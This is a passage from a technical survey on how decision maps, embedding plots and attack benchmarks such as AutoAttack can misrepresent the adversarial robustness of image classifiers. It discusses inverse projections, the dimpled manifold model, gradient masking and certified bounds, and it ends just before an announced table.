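A short step of length $s$ on the map changes the image by at most about $E s$. In the direction of greatest stretch, the change is at least $E s / \sqrt{2}$. On a map 300 pixels wide with coordinates from 0 to 1, ten pixels are a step of 0.033. This step changes the image by at most 0.1 where $E = 3$, but can change it by as much as 2 where $E = 60$.

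A high value near a line means that pixels on either side of it stand for very different images. The label changes somewhere between those images, but the line's exact position and any small details along it are unreliable. Machado and colleagues marked three areas of high expansion on their MNIST map. One was deep inside a single class, where it does not make the map misleading. The other two were near lines, whose positions could mislead a reader.

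The 2025 comparison suggests that this is common. On the DBM and SDBM maps, the areas of high expansion matched the lines between classes quite well. This is probably because the projection leaves only a narrow gap between two clusters, so the inverse projection has to turn one kind of image into another within a few pixels. Distances on these maps are therefore least reliable near the lines, where readers are most likely to want to use them.

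### Perturbed images leave the surface

An adversarial perturbation can change any pixel value, whereas a move on the map can change the image only along the surface. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, a perturbation in a random direction would typically have only about 2.6% of its length along the surface. Adversarial perturbations are not random, but the objectives used to compute them do not include the inverse projection, so nothing keeps the perturbed image on the surface.

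The chain rule shows what the map leaves out. As a position moves across the map, the class scores change at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} \, J$$

An attack that uses gradients works with $\partial z / \partial x$, which covers every direction among images. The map reflects only the product of this gradient with $J$, which covers just the two directions along the surface. If the scores change steeply at right angles to the surface and hardly at all along it, a tiny perturbation can change the label of an image in the middle of a uniformly coloured area. Machado and colleagues also plotted the norm of the product and found that the scores often changed a good deal within an area of one colour. Unlike their distance view, this plot still covers only directions along the surface.

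The boundary that a perturbed image crosses may therefore not appear on the map at all. Machado and colleagues place a new image $x'$ on an existing map by searching for the position whose own image is closest to it:

$$\hat{u}(x') = \arg\min_{u} \| P^{-1}(u) - x' \|_2^2$$

In the three-pixel example, the classifier labels the clean image (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) an airplane and the perturbed image (0.3, 0.4, 0.53) a bird. Both appear on the map at (0.3, 0.4), which has the airplane colour. That colour is correct for the clean image but not for the perturbed one. A perturbed point on the colour of its old class therefore does not show that the attack failed.

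The distance remaining after the search, 0.03 in this example, measures how far the image is from the surface. Printing this distance next to each point would show readers when the colour beneath the point belongs to a noticeably different image.

With real data, most clean images lie off the surface too. The best version of NNInv reconstructs MNIST digits with an average error of 0.062 per pixel. A digit with that error is at an $L_2$ distance of at least $0.062 \times \sqrt{784}$, or 1.7, from its reconstruction. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary CW attack needed an average $L_2$ distance of 2.05 on MNIST. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that reconstruction can move a digit about as far as a successful attack does.

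DeepView is a partial exception because its surface can bend to pass through a perturbed image used in the fit. It may have done so at the pocket of car colour among the ships. Other perturbations of the same ship could cross the boundary elsewhere without appearing on the map.

### Choosing a better surface

The 2025 comparison covered every inverse projection that Wang and Telea knew of: NNInv, SDBM, DeepView, iLAMP, iMDS (which inverts MDS) and a method based on radial basis functions (RBF). All six produced essentially two-dimensional structures, but the structures differed in how smooth they were and how closely they fitted the data.

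iLAMP and RBF return every fitted image exactly. On the iris data, however, iLAMP's surface broke up into loose triangles, which reached more of the space but made the map hard to read. The images that iMDS returned for MNIST had an estimated dimension of 28.7, higher than that of the digits themselves, because they were basically noise. The reconstruction error was more than ten million times that of NNInv, SDBM or DeepView. A high dimension is thus no proof that a map covers the data well.

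Wang and Telea recommend the smoother surfaces of DBM, SDBM and UMAP with RBF. These produce fewer ragged lines that come from the surface itself, but they do not show any more of the missing boundary. RBF is useful for plotting attacks because it can reproduce clean and perturbed images exactly if both are in the fit. But it stretches the plane most near the data points, so the distance between an image and its perturbed version would be hard to read.

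ShapDBM projects Shapley values instead of pixel values. This changes where the surface lies, but it is still one fixed surface, as Watkin and colleagues acknowledge. The method is also slow, taking about 21 hours for the full house-number collection. A map from 10,000 of these images took about 3 hours, and its map accuracy of 86.2% was about the same as for the full collection.

The images that ShapDBM returns resemble the originals less than those from an ordinary map. Watkin and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because the map shows how the classifier behaves farther from the data. It is a disadvantage for studying attacks, since a perturbed image lies very close to a real one.

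### Moving the surface

*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. Its method, loss-controlled inverse projection, trains one network to summarise, in a code of 16 numbers, what the projection has lost about each image. A second network, the decoder, turns a map position and a code back into an image. A third is trained to predict the position from the code, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail, so that the code holds only information that the position lacks. On MNIST with t-SNE, the position mostly determined the digit, and the code determined the style of handwriting.

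Positions between the data points get their code $z_u$ by interpolation, which produces an ordinary fixed surface. To move it, the user picks a source position $u_s$ and a target image $x_t$. The image at position $u$ then becomes

$$\text{Dec}\Big( u,\; z_u + \alpha \, e^{-\|u - u_s\|^2 / 2\sigma^2} \, \big( \text{Enc}(x_t) - z_{u_s} \big) \Big)$$

where Enc computes a code from an image and Dec is the decoder. The user sets the strength of the pull with $\alpha$ and its reach across the map with $\sigma$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the surface away from the target.

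Wang and colleagues estimated that the fixed surface has a dimension of about 2. The estimate rose to about 3 when they combined the surfaces for a single target and 50 values of $\alpha$, so moving the surface does add new images. More targets can add more dimensions, but the decoder receives only two coordinates and 16 code numbers, so all the surfaces it can produce together have at most 18 dimensions, compared with 784 for the space of MNIST images.

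They demonstrated moving decision maps only on artificial data with three numbers per example and six classes. As they pulled the surface towards a target and then pushed it away, the map showed parts of the classifier's regions that did not appear when the surface was fixed. Their experiments with digits, clothing and animal faces tested the quality of the returned images, not maps of an image classifier.

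It is uncertain whether the method would help with attacks. Wang and colleagues say that it cannot reach beyond the convex hull of the data, and that users may not know which features of an image they are controlling. A perturbed image could serve as the target, but the networks would probably discard most of a faint perturbation because they learn to reproduce clean images from only 18 numbers. The surface would then move towards a clean-looking version of the target.

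The distance and expansion views can be added to many maps if the classifier and the inverse projection are differentiable, but they do not extend the surface either. Machado dos Reis (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* includes both views, calls the limited coverage structural and notes that the inverse projection, not the user, determines where the surface lies.

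Researchers can also study the boundary directly in image space, without a map. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes earlier direct methods as limited to one or two dimensions of the boundary at a time. Its method uses an untargeted attack to find points close to the boundary, then measures how the boundary curves in high-dimensional subspaces centred on images from the dataset.

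## How the boundary changes when the model is trained on perturbed images

Adversarial training changes a network's weights, which moves its decision boundary. Plots of the network before and after training can show this change, but if they are fitted separately, they can differ because of their layout alone.

### Making two plots comparable

Using one projection for both networks does not fully solve the problem, because the numbers in their embeddings need not mean the same thing. Suppose a second network computes the same 512 numbers as the first but in a different order, and its final layer lists its weights in that new order too. If the matrix $Q$ does the reordering, every class score stays the same:

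$$(Q w_c) \cdot (Q h) + b_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The two networks agree on every image, but a projection fitted on the first would put the second's points in the wrong places. Networks trained from different random starts probably differ in at least this way. Snapshots of one network at successive stages of training are safer to compare because the embeddings usually change gradually.

Decision maps built from images avoid the problem because both networks can classify the same images. For embeddings, one can rotate the second set to match the first as closely as possible before projecting, or train the projection to change slowly.

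### Time-travelling visualisation

Yang, Lin and colleagues used the last approach, which they call time-travelling visualisation, in *DeepVisualInsight* (2022). For each saved stage of training, they fit an autoencoder, a pair of small neural networks. The encoder turns an embedding into a position in the plane, and the decoder turns a position back into an embedding. The classifier's final layer then scores this embedding, and the scores determine the position's colour. Positions where the two highest class scores are nearly equal are left white. Because the decoder returns embeddings, the lines on these maps represent the boundary in embedding space, unlike those on the decision maps described earlier.

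The autoencoders have to preserve four properties:

- An embedding keeps its nearest neighbours in the plane.
- It also keeps its nearest boundary points.
- Encoding and then decoding an embedding returns nearly the same embedding. Errors cost more in the numbers that strongly affect the two highest class scores.
- An image whose neighbours stay the same from one stage to the next also stays in roughly the same place.

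Yang and colleagues find boundary points by blending two images from different predicted classes until the network scores its top two classes almost equally. They add one such point for every ten images. The second property preserves which boundary points are nearest but not their distances. Blends also tend to reach the boundary far from either image, while an attack finds a crossing close by, so a point's distance to the white band does not measure its margin.

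For continuity, each autoencoder starts from the weights of its predecessor and pays a penalty for changing them:

$$L_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \| W_t - W_{t-1} \|^2$$

Here $W_t$ holds the autoencoder's weights at stage $t$, and $s_i$ is the share of image $i$'s nearest neighbours that stay the same between the two stages. The penalty for changing the map shrinks as training rearranges more of these neighbourhoods.

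Yang and colleagues tested continuity by correlating $s_i$ with the distance that each point moved. Points with stable neighbours should move least, so a value closer to −1 is better. These are the results for test images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVisualInsight | −0.498 | −0.611 | −0.632 |
| The same without the penalty | −0.460 | −0.466 | −0.286 |
| UMAP with transfer learning between stages | −0.448 | −0.578 | −0.613 |

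The advantage over UMAP is small. On CIFAR-10, a correlation of −0.498 means that changes in neighbours account for about a quarter of the variance in how far points move. The rest could be real movement that the neighbour counts don't capture, or drift in the map. A modest shift of a single point is therefore weak evidence that the network treats that image differently.

On the other properties, DeepVisualInsight preserved boundary neighbours far better than UMAP, and about matched it on ordinary neighbours and on the share of embeddings that keep their label after encoding and decoding. t-SNE preserved more neighbours among the training images, but it has no built-in inverse projection. Yang and colleagues also found that DeepView hardly preserved the classifier's predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the 83.3% that DeepView's developers measured on held-out CIFAR-10 images, although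 the two set-ups differ.

### One cat among the dogs

The motivating example follows a CIFAR-10 classifier through three iterations of adversarial training. Accuracy on perturbed images rose from 51.3% to 67.8% and then 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 90.3% and then 89.9%. The maps show one test image of a cat and its ten nearest perturbed images, whose correct label is dog. As training proceeds, both the perturbed images and the cat image move into the dog area.

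Yang and colleagues interpret this as the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which the accuracy figures already establish. The map adds a possible mechanism: the network may start misclassifying some clean images because they resemble the perturbed images it is learning to classify. One hand-picked cat image cannot show how often this happens. Comparing the cat and dog scores of every newly misclassified image across the three iterations would show this without a projection.

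*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) provides some independent support for the mechanism. It reports "conflicting dynamics" in adversarial training, where the margins of many vulnerable images shrink as the boundary moves. To counter this, it proposes a training method that prioritizes moving the boundary away from the most vulnerable images.

### The dimpled manifold model

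Natural images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel suggest that the decision boundary is like a sheet lying almost flat against this surface. Drawings usually show the boundary as a wall that stands across the surface and separates cats from dogs.

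Under the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the first, called clinging, the boundary moves close to the whole image surface, usually quickly. In the second, called dimpling, it bends gently to pass below the training images of one class and above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's class scores change steeply at right angles to the surface. Training doesn't penalise this steepness because no training images lie off the surface.

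An attack then only has to push an image a short way off the surface to cross the sheet. This would explain why perturbations are so small and why they look like noise instead of the target class. The earlier three-pixel example has the same geometry, with every image on the map 0.02 from a boundary that the map did not show.

The model also predicts that adversarial training deepens the dimples, because perturbed images with correct labels thicken the image surface. The distance to the boundary should therefore grow in directions off the surface but change little along it. Shamir and colleagues add that the boundary must make sharper turns and may miss small clusters of images, which would explain the lost accuracy. They illustrate the deepening only on artificial data with three numbers per example.

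Toy networks in two and three dimensions also showed both phases clearly. Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from the CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary during training. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further.

### Off the surface, by preference or by chance

In their other main test, they compared attacks along the surface with attacks at right angles to it. They approximated the surface with an autoencoder, using 16 of 784 directions for MNIST, 128 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 of 150,528 for ImageNet. They then restricted each PGD step to one kind of direction or the other. The first three rows below give the average $L_2$ length of a successful perturbation.

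| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Off the surface only | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| On the surface only | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Total length of an unrestricted perturbation ÷ its length along the surface | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |

Staying on the surface makes the attack four to six times as long, but the last row, which Shamir and colleagues calculated themselves, makes this weaker support than it first appears. In a space with $n$ dimensions, a random direction is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as its part along a surface with $k$ dimensions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations avoided the surface more than random directions would.

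The ratio largely determines the other rows too. In DeepFool's linear approximation, removing a lead of $m$ takes a perturbation of length $m/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the lead. Along the surface, only the part $g_{\text{on}}$ of the gradient counts, so the perturbation is longer by the factor

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|g_{\text{on}}\|}$$

An unrestricted perturbation follows $g$, so this factor should equal the ratio in the fourth row. The measured factors are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7, close to the ratios of 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5. A boundary tilted at random relative to the image surface would produce a similar table, because so few directions lie along the surface.

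The approximate surface is also coarse. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, although the mean squared error that Shamir and colleagues report would imply about 0.55. Both distances are larger than the 0.30 between an image and the boundary, so the experiment can compare directions but cannot show that the boundary lies close to the surface.

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites two theoretical studies that link the gap in dimension to vulnerability. Experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) support a related explanation, that images are close to a boundary largely because they have so many dimensions.

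Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled images that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. These images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of a class. If each class region fills nearly the whole space, every image is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

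The sampling method may account for part of that correlation. Each sample starts as random noise, which spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, and the search stops once confidence passes 90%. Reaching that threshold takes a larger change for a robust network than for a fragile one, so the robust network's samples end up farther from the noise. This by itself could lower their measured dimension.

### Measured boundaries before and after

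In direct measurements, the boundary is also close to most images, but its movement during training only partly matches the two phases. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate the distance from images to the boundary after every epoch, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped in the first epoch, then shrank, and continued to shrink late in training when accuracy had almost stopped improving. Clinging would account for the shrinkage, but the initial jump fits less well, as does the late decline, since Shamir and colleagues saw the distance level off. The two studies used different networks, and both estimated the distance with attacks that may miss the nearest point on the boundary.

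When half of each training batch was adversarially perturbed, the margins stayed much larger. On MNIST the average $L_2$ margin was nearly twice that of ordinary training, even though the attack used in training limited the $L_\infty$ norm. But the margins of misclassified images shrank under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards these images to correct their predicted labels.

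For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* finds the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The table gives accuracy when perturbations are restricted to the first direction or to the tenth.

| $L_2$ length | Ordinary training, 1st | Ordinary training, 10th | Adversarial training, 1st | Adversarial training, 10th |
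|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training moved the boundary away in all ten directions, not just the one that an attack would choose.

The search found 50 perturbation directions for every image, which is also evidence against a nearly flat boundary. If the first perturbation points straight at a flat boundary, no direction at right angles to it reaches that boundary. With ten classes, nine such boundaries separate an image's class from the others, so the search could find at most nine directions. The boundary must therefore bend a good deal within a short distance.

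Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near perturbed images and between pairs of test images. This seems to contradict the sharper turns that Shamir and colleagues expect, but the measurements cover only selected boundary points around 50 images. A deep dimple could have a flat floor at those points and steep sides elsewhere.

In the smaller of two architectures, adversarial training made the wrong classes around an image more varied for eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. In a plot of embeddings, the perturbed images of one class might therefore scatter over more clusters, even though the network has become more robust.

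### Perturbations as real features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) start from what the network learns, not from the shape of its boundary. They argue that perturbations exploit patterns that really do predict the label but that people do not notice. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, restates their definitions. A feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into one number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, it is useful if it correlates with the label. Its robust usefulness is what remains after the worst perturbation within the budget:

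$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \, f(x + \delta) \Big]$$

Suppose a faint texture averages 0.5 in cats ($y = 1$) and −0.5 in dogs ($y = -1$). Its usefulness is 0.5. If a perturbation can shift it by 0.8 in either direction, its robust usefulness is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. A network that relies on this texture therefore gains accuracy but becomes easy to fool.

The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether perturbations contain features that also help classify real images. In a two-class version, the researchers perturb every cat image until a first network classifies it as a dog, and every dog image until the network classifies it as a cat. They then train a second network on only these images, using the first network's labels, all of which look wrong to a person. The second network still classifies many unaltered cats and dogs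 correctly, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real images.

Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below the cats. The attack moves each cat down by $2\epsilon$, and the second network learns to call it a dog. The second network's boundary must therefore pass above the shifted cat. If it passes $\epsilon$ above, it is in the same place as the first network's boundary, and the original cat is on the cat side. They regard the two accounts as compatible and associate the off-surface directions with the features people miss.

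### Observations that would separate the two views

Both views predict the result with the wrong labels, so other evidence is needed to decide between them. One candidate is transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool another. Transfer follows naturally if different networks learn the same predictive features, while Shamir and colleagues call it their main open problem. However, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that neither transfer nor teach a second network anything useful, so predictive features cannot explain every perturbation.

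A sharper test would be to remove the part of each clean photograph that lies along the image surface, train a new classifier on the remainder and test it on new photographs. Accuracy well above chance would mean that the off-surface part carries information about the class, as the features view implies, while accuracy at chance would favour a purely geometric account. The test needs a much more accurate model of the surface than the autoencoder above, whose errors could include visible detail. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) addresses a related question using PCA on the training images. The directions of greatest variance contributed very little to perturbations, which suggests that perturbations move images off the surface, but the analysis could not show whether the remaining directions hold predictive features.

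No projection of embeddings can supply this evidence, because both views concern directions among images. A flat cut through image space could test part of the dimpled manifold model. Take an image $x$, a direction $a$ along the surface and a direction $b$ at right angles to it, both of length one, and colour each position $(s, t)$ by the label of

$$x + s\,a + t\,b$$

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* draws similar cuts, but along adversarial directions. These cuts preserve distances exactly, and the same cut can be used for two networks. Given the average CIFAR-10 distances from the attacks on and off the surface, a straight boundary would cross the vertical axis at 0.305 and the horizontal axis at 1.87, a slope of about 9 degrees. A randomly tilted boundary would look much the same around one image. A longer cut that follows the surface from a cat to a dog would be more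 distinctive. Under the dimpled manifold model, the boundary should stay close to the surface all the way and pass from one side to the other, whereas a boundary that crosses the surface like a wall would be close only at the crossing. Such a picture could count against the dimpled manifold model, but it would not test the features view, which depends on what another network can learn from the perturbations.

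## What the pictures say about robustness

In many plots of adversarially trained networks, the perturbed points lie close to their clean originals and wide gaps separate the classes, but a network that produces such a plot may not be robust. Even if the projection is perfect, a distance among embeddings has no fixed relation to a distance among images, and the plot contains only the perturbations that an attack managed to find. *Panda or Gibbon?* nevertheless infers robustness from how little the points move, and some researchers have built defences on the idea that an attacker cannot easily confuse classes that lie far apart.

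### A wide gap can carry a weak guarantee

An attacker has to overcome the margin among images. A large margin among embeddings makes that harder only if the network does not stretch small changes to the image into large changes to the embedding. Suppose the embedding changes at most $L$ times as much as the image:

$$\| h(x+\delta) - h(x) \| \le L \, \| \delta \|$$

The smallest $L$ for which this always holds is the network's Lipschitz constant. To change the label, a perturbation must move the embedding at least as far as the margin among embeddings, $m_{\text{emb}}$. So $L \|\delta\|$ must be at least $m_{\text{emb}}$, which gives a lower limit on the margin among images:

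$$m_{\text{img}} \ge \frac{m_{\text{emb}}}{L}$$

| Network | Margin among embeddings | $L$ | Guaranteed margin among images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Network A's embeddings are ten times farther from the boundary, but its guarantee is ten times weaker, so we cannot rank the two networks by that distance alone. A is not necessarily less robust, because its true margin among images may be well above 0.01.

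The scale of an embedding is also arbitrary. Multiplying all 512 numbers by 100 and dividing the final layer's weights by 100 leaves every class score, and therefore every label, the same. The margin in embedding space and $L$ both grow by a factor of 100, so the guarantee is unchanged. A PCA plot of the new embeddings is 100 times as wide. t-SNE and UMAP adapt to local distances, so their plots would not change.

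Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known $L$, give a version of the bound that uses the class scores. If $i$ is the predicted class and $L$ now limits how fast the whole list of scores changes, no perturbation up to this $L_2$ length can alter the label:

$$\frac{z_i(x) - \max_{j \ne i} z_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\, L}$$

The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. For the airplane with scores of 4.0 and 3.5, the guarantee is 0.35 if $L = 1$ but only 0.00035 if $L = 1{,}000$.

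For most trained networks, nobody knows $L$. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a very loose upper limit. If each of twenty layers can double a change, the limit is about a million, even though probably no change to an image is doubled by every layer. Brau and colleagues conclude that a large lead in class score gives no information about robustness unless $L$ is known and small.

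Embeddings can be more informative within a single network. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested 32 adversarially trained networks to see whether the images whose embeddings are closest to a decision boundary are also the closest to one in input space. They call this property margin consistency. They used the gap between the top two class scores as a stand-in for the distance in embedding space, and estimated the distance in input space with an attack that searches for the nearest misclassified image.

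Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the share of image pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks, so the rankings agreed on 84% to 93% of pairs. For the other two networks it was 0.28 and 0.43. The network with 0.43 had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, so a network can be comparatively robust even if its embeddings are a poor guide to which images are vulnerable.

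This result supports only the inference that, in most adversarially trained networks, an embedding close to a hyperplane probably belongs to an image close to the boundary, which is less than readers usually infer. A t-SNE or UMAP plot does not preserve the distance to the hyperplane, so it has to be computed separately. The result does not compare one network with another. Ngnawé and colleagues also note that neural collapse could destroy the relation. If every embedding sat exactly on its class mean, the clusters would be as tight as possible, but all images of a class would have the same margin in embedding space. That margin would not show which images are more vulnerable, even if their margins in image space differed widely.

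### Tidy plots from failed attacks

If an attack fails, its perturbed points will often stay among clean points of the correct class, even if a better attack would have succeeded. An attack can fail because of gradient masking, a term that *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses for defences that, intentionally or not, make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker. The model often remains vulnerable to attacks that do not need gradients.

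The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how easily this can happen:

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_y)\, \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \nabla_x z_i$$

Every term in the loss gradient contains the probability of one wrong class or the total probability of all wrong classes. With two classes and a lead of 2 in class score, the correct class has a probability of 88%. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no label and doesn't move the decision boundary in image space, but it raises the lead to 200. The wrong class's probability drops to about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for the number format that most networks use, so the computed gradient is zero. FGSM and BIM use only the gradient's sign, which is also zero, so they leave the image unchanged and its projected point lies exactly on the clean one.

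In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and 79.7% under a version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss, so a plot made with that attack would have shown an almost perfectly robust network. But nearly all the gradient's entries were zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss was enough to make PGD effective, and a combination of four attacks cut accuracy to 40.2%.

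Gradients can also be missing or wrong because part of the network is not differentiable, or vary from run to run because the network adds random noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind.

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) is the closest test of whether a tidy plot implies a robust network. Its defence adds a term to the training loss that pulls each embedding towards a learned centre for its class and pushes it away from the centres of other classes. The opening figure plots penultimate-layer embeddings before and after a PGD attack. The attacked image leaves the region of its true class with ordinary training but stays there with the defence.

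Croce and Hein later attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with a budget of 8/255. Its reported robust accuracy was 32.32%.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 89.16% |
| Improved PGD, cross-entropy loss | 8.16% |
| Improved PGD, a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | 1.13% |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation | 0.71% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 33.91% |
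| Best of the four for each image | 0.28% |

The embeddings of different classes were far apart, but almost every image had a misclassified neighbour within the perturbation budget. The original attack was probably too weak. Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget, while the improved version took 100 steps and adjusted their size as it went. Gradient masking is not the obvious explanation, because the gradient-based attacks did far better than the one that did not use gradients.

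Mustafa and colleagues had looked for signs of gradient masking. Iterative attacks beat single-step ones, attackers with full access beat those without it, and larger budgets did more damage, all as expected when gradients are not masked. Failing these checks is a clear warning, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows by counterexample that a defence can pass them and still owe its apparent robustness to poor gradients.

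### How researchers measure robustness now

The combination of four attacks in the table is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The second of these replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences, which in its untargeted form is

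$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so that trick no longer hides the gradient. FAB and Square Attack add variety, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published networks, robust accuracy came out lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8.

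The difference is smaller for well-trained recent networks, but it persists. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the robust accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. Two networks also swapped rank. One led the other by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack, although the second difference is only seven of the 1,000 test images.

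According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies found that AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of defences that clean up an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, again because of poor gradients. *AMRM-Pure* attacks these defences with 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, checks a network for gradient masking and then attacks it in several norms, since a network that resists one kind of perturbation can fail against another.

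Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certified bound limits it from below by proving, for each image, that no perturbation within some distance changes the label. Brau and colleagues compare three ways to obtain one:

- Formal verification treats the network and the budget as a system of constraints and asks a solver whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. Exact answers take too long for large networks, so current tools solve a simplified problem that sometimes leaves the question open.
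- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The larger the majority, the larger the guaranteed distance, but the guarantee holds only with high probability and needs many passes through the network.
- Lipschitz-bounded networks keep $L$ small by design, usually at 1, so the formula with the lead in class score gives a guarantee after a single pass.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. If it is 40% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 55%, both computed without a projection, the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

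### Forty-eight networks and two rankings

Accuracy under attack measures label changes but not how far the embeddings moved. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) argue in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* that researchers should report both accuracy and embedding movement, because the two measures ranked the same defences in opposite orders in their experiments.

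They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, each with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Three networks saw only clean images. The other 45 underwent adversarial training with one of three attacks at one of five budgets, with three random seeds for each combination. All three attacks take a single step along the gradient $g$ and differ only in how they scale it:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_{L_2} = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta_{L_\infty} = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

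The budgets for FGSM and the $L_\infty$ attack ran from 2/255 to 32/255, doubling each time, and those for the $L_2$ attack from 0.125 to 2.

Ismalej and colleagues compared clean and perturbed embeddings by projecting both into three dimensions with M-PHATE. This method extends PHATE, which links similar points in a graph, simulates a random walk along the links to capture the wider layout, and positions the points accordingly. M-PHATE handles several versions of the same data by building a separate graph, or slice, for each version and linking every item to itself across slices. Here, one slice held the embeddings of 1,000 clean test images and the other held those of their perturbed versions.

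Ismalej and colleagues then took three measurements on the three-dimensional coordinates:

- Normalised displacement is the average distance between a clean point and its perturbed version, divided by the median distance between two clean points. The division removes the arbitrary scale of the embedding.
- Distribution distance, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the two sets as wholes. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, so it is zero when the sets have the same distribution. Similarity falls with distance along a bell curve.
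- Neighbour recovery is the share of perturbed points that have their own clean original among their ten nearest clean neighbours. With 1,000 clean points, chance alone would give 1%.

If an attack succeeds, a perturbed point next to its own original counts as a miss under POP-2 but as a success under neighbour recovery.

The table shows how much accuracy each type of network lost to the attack it had trained on, followed by the two geometric measures for the networks trained on the $L_\infty$ attack. Ismalej and colleagues averaged these two measures over all three attacks.

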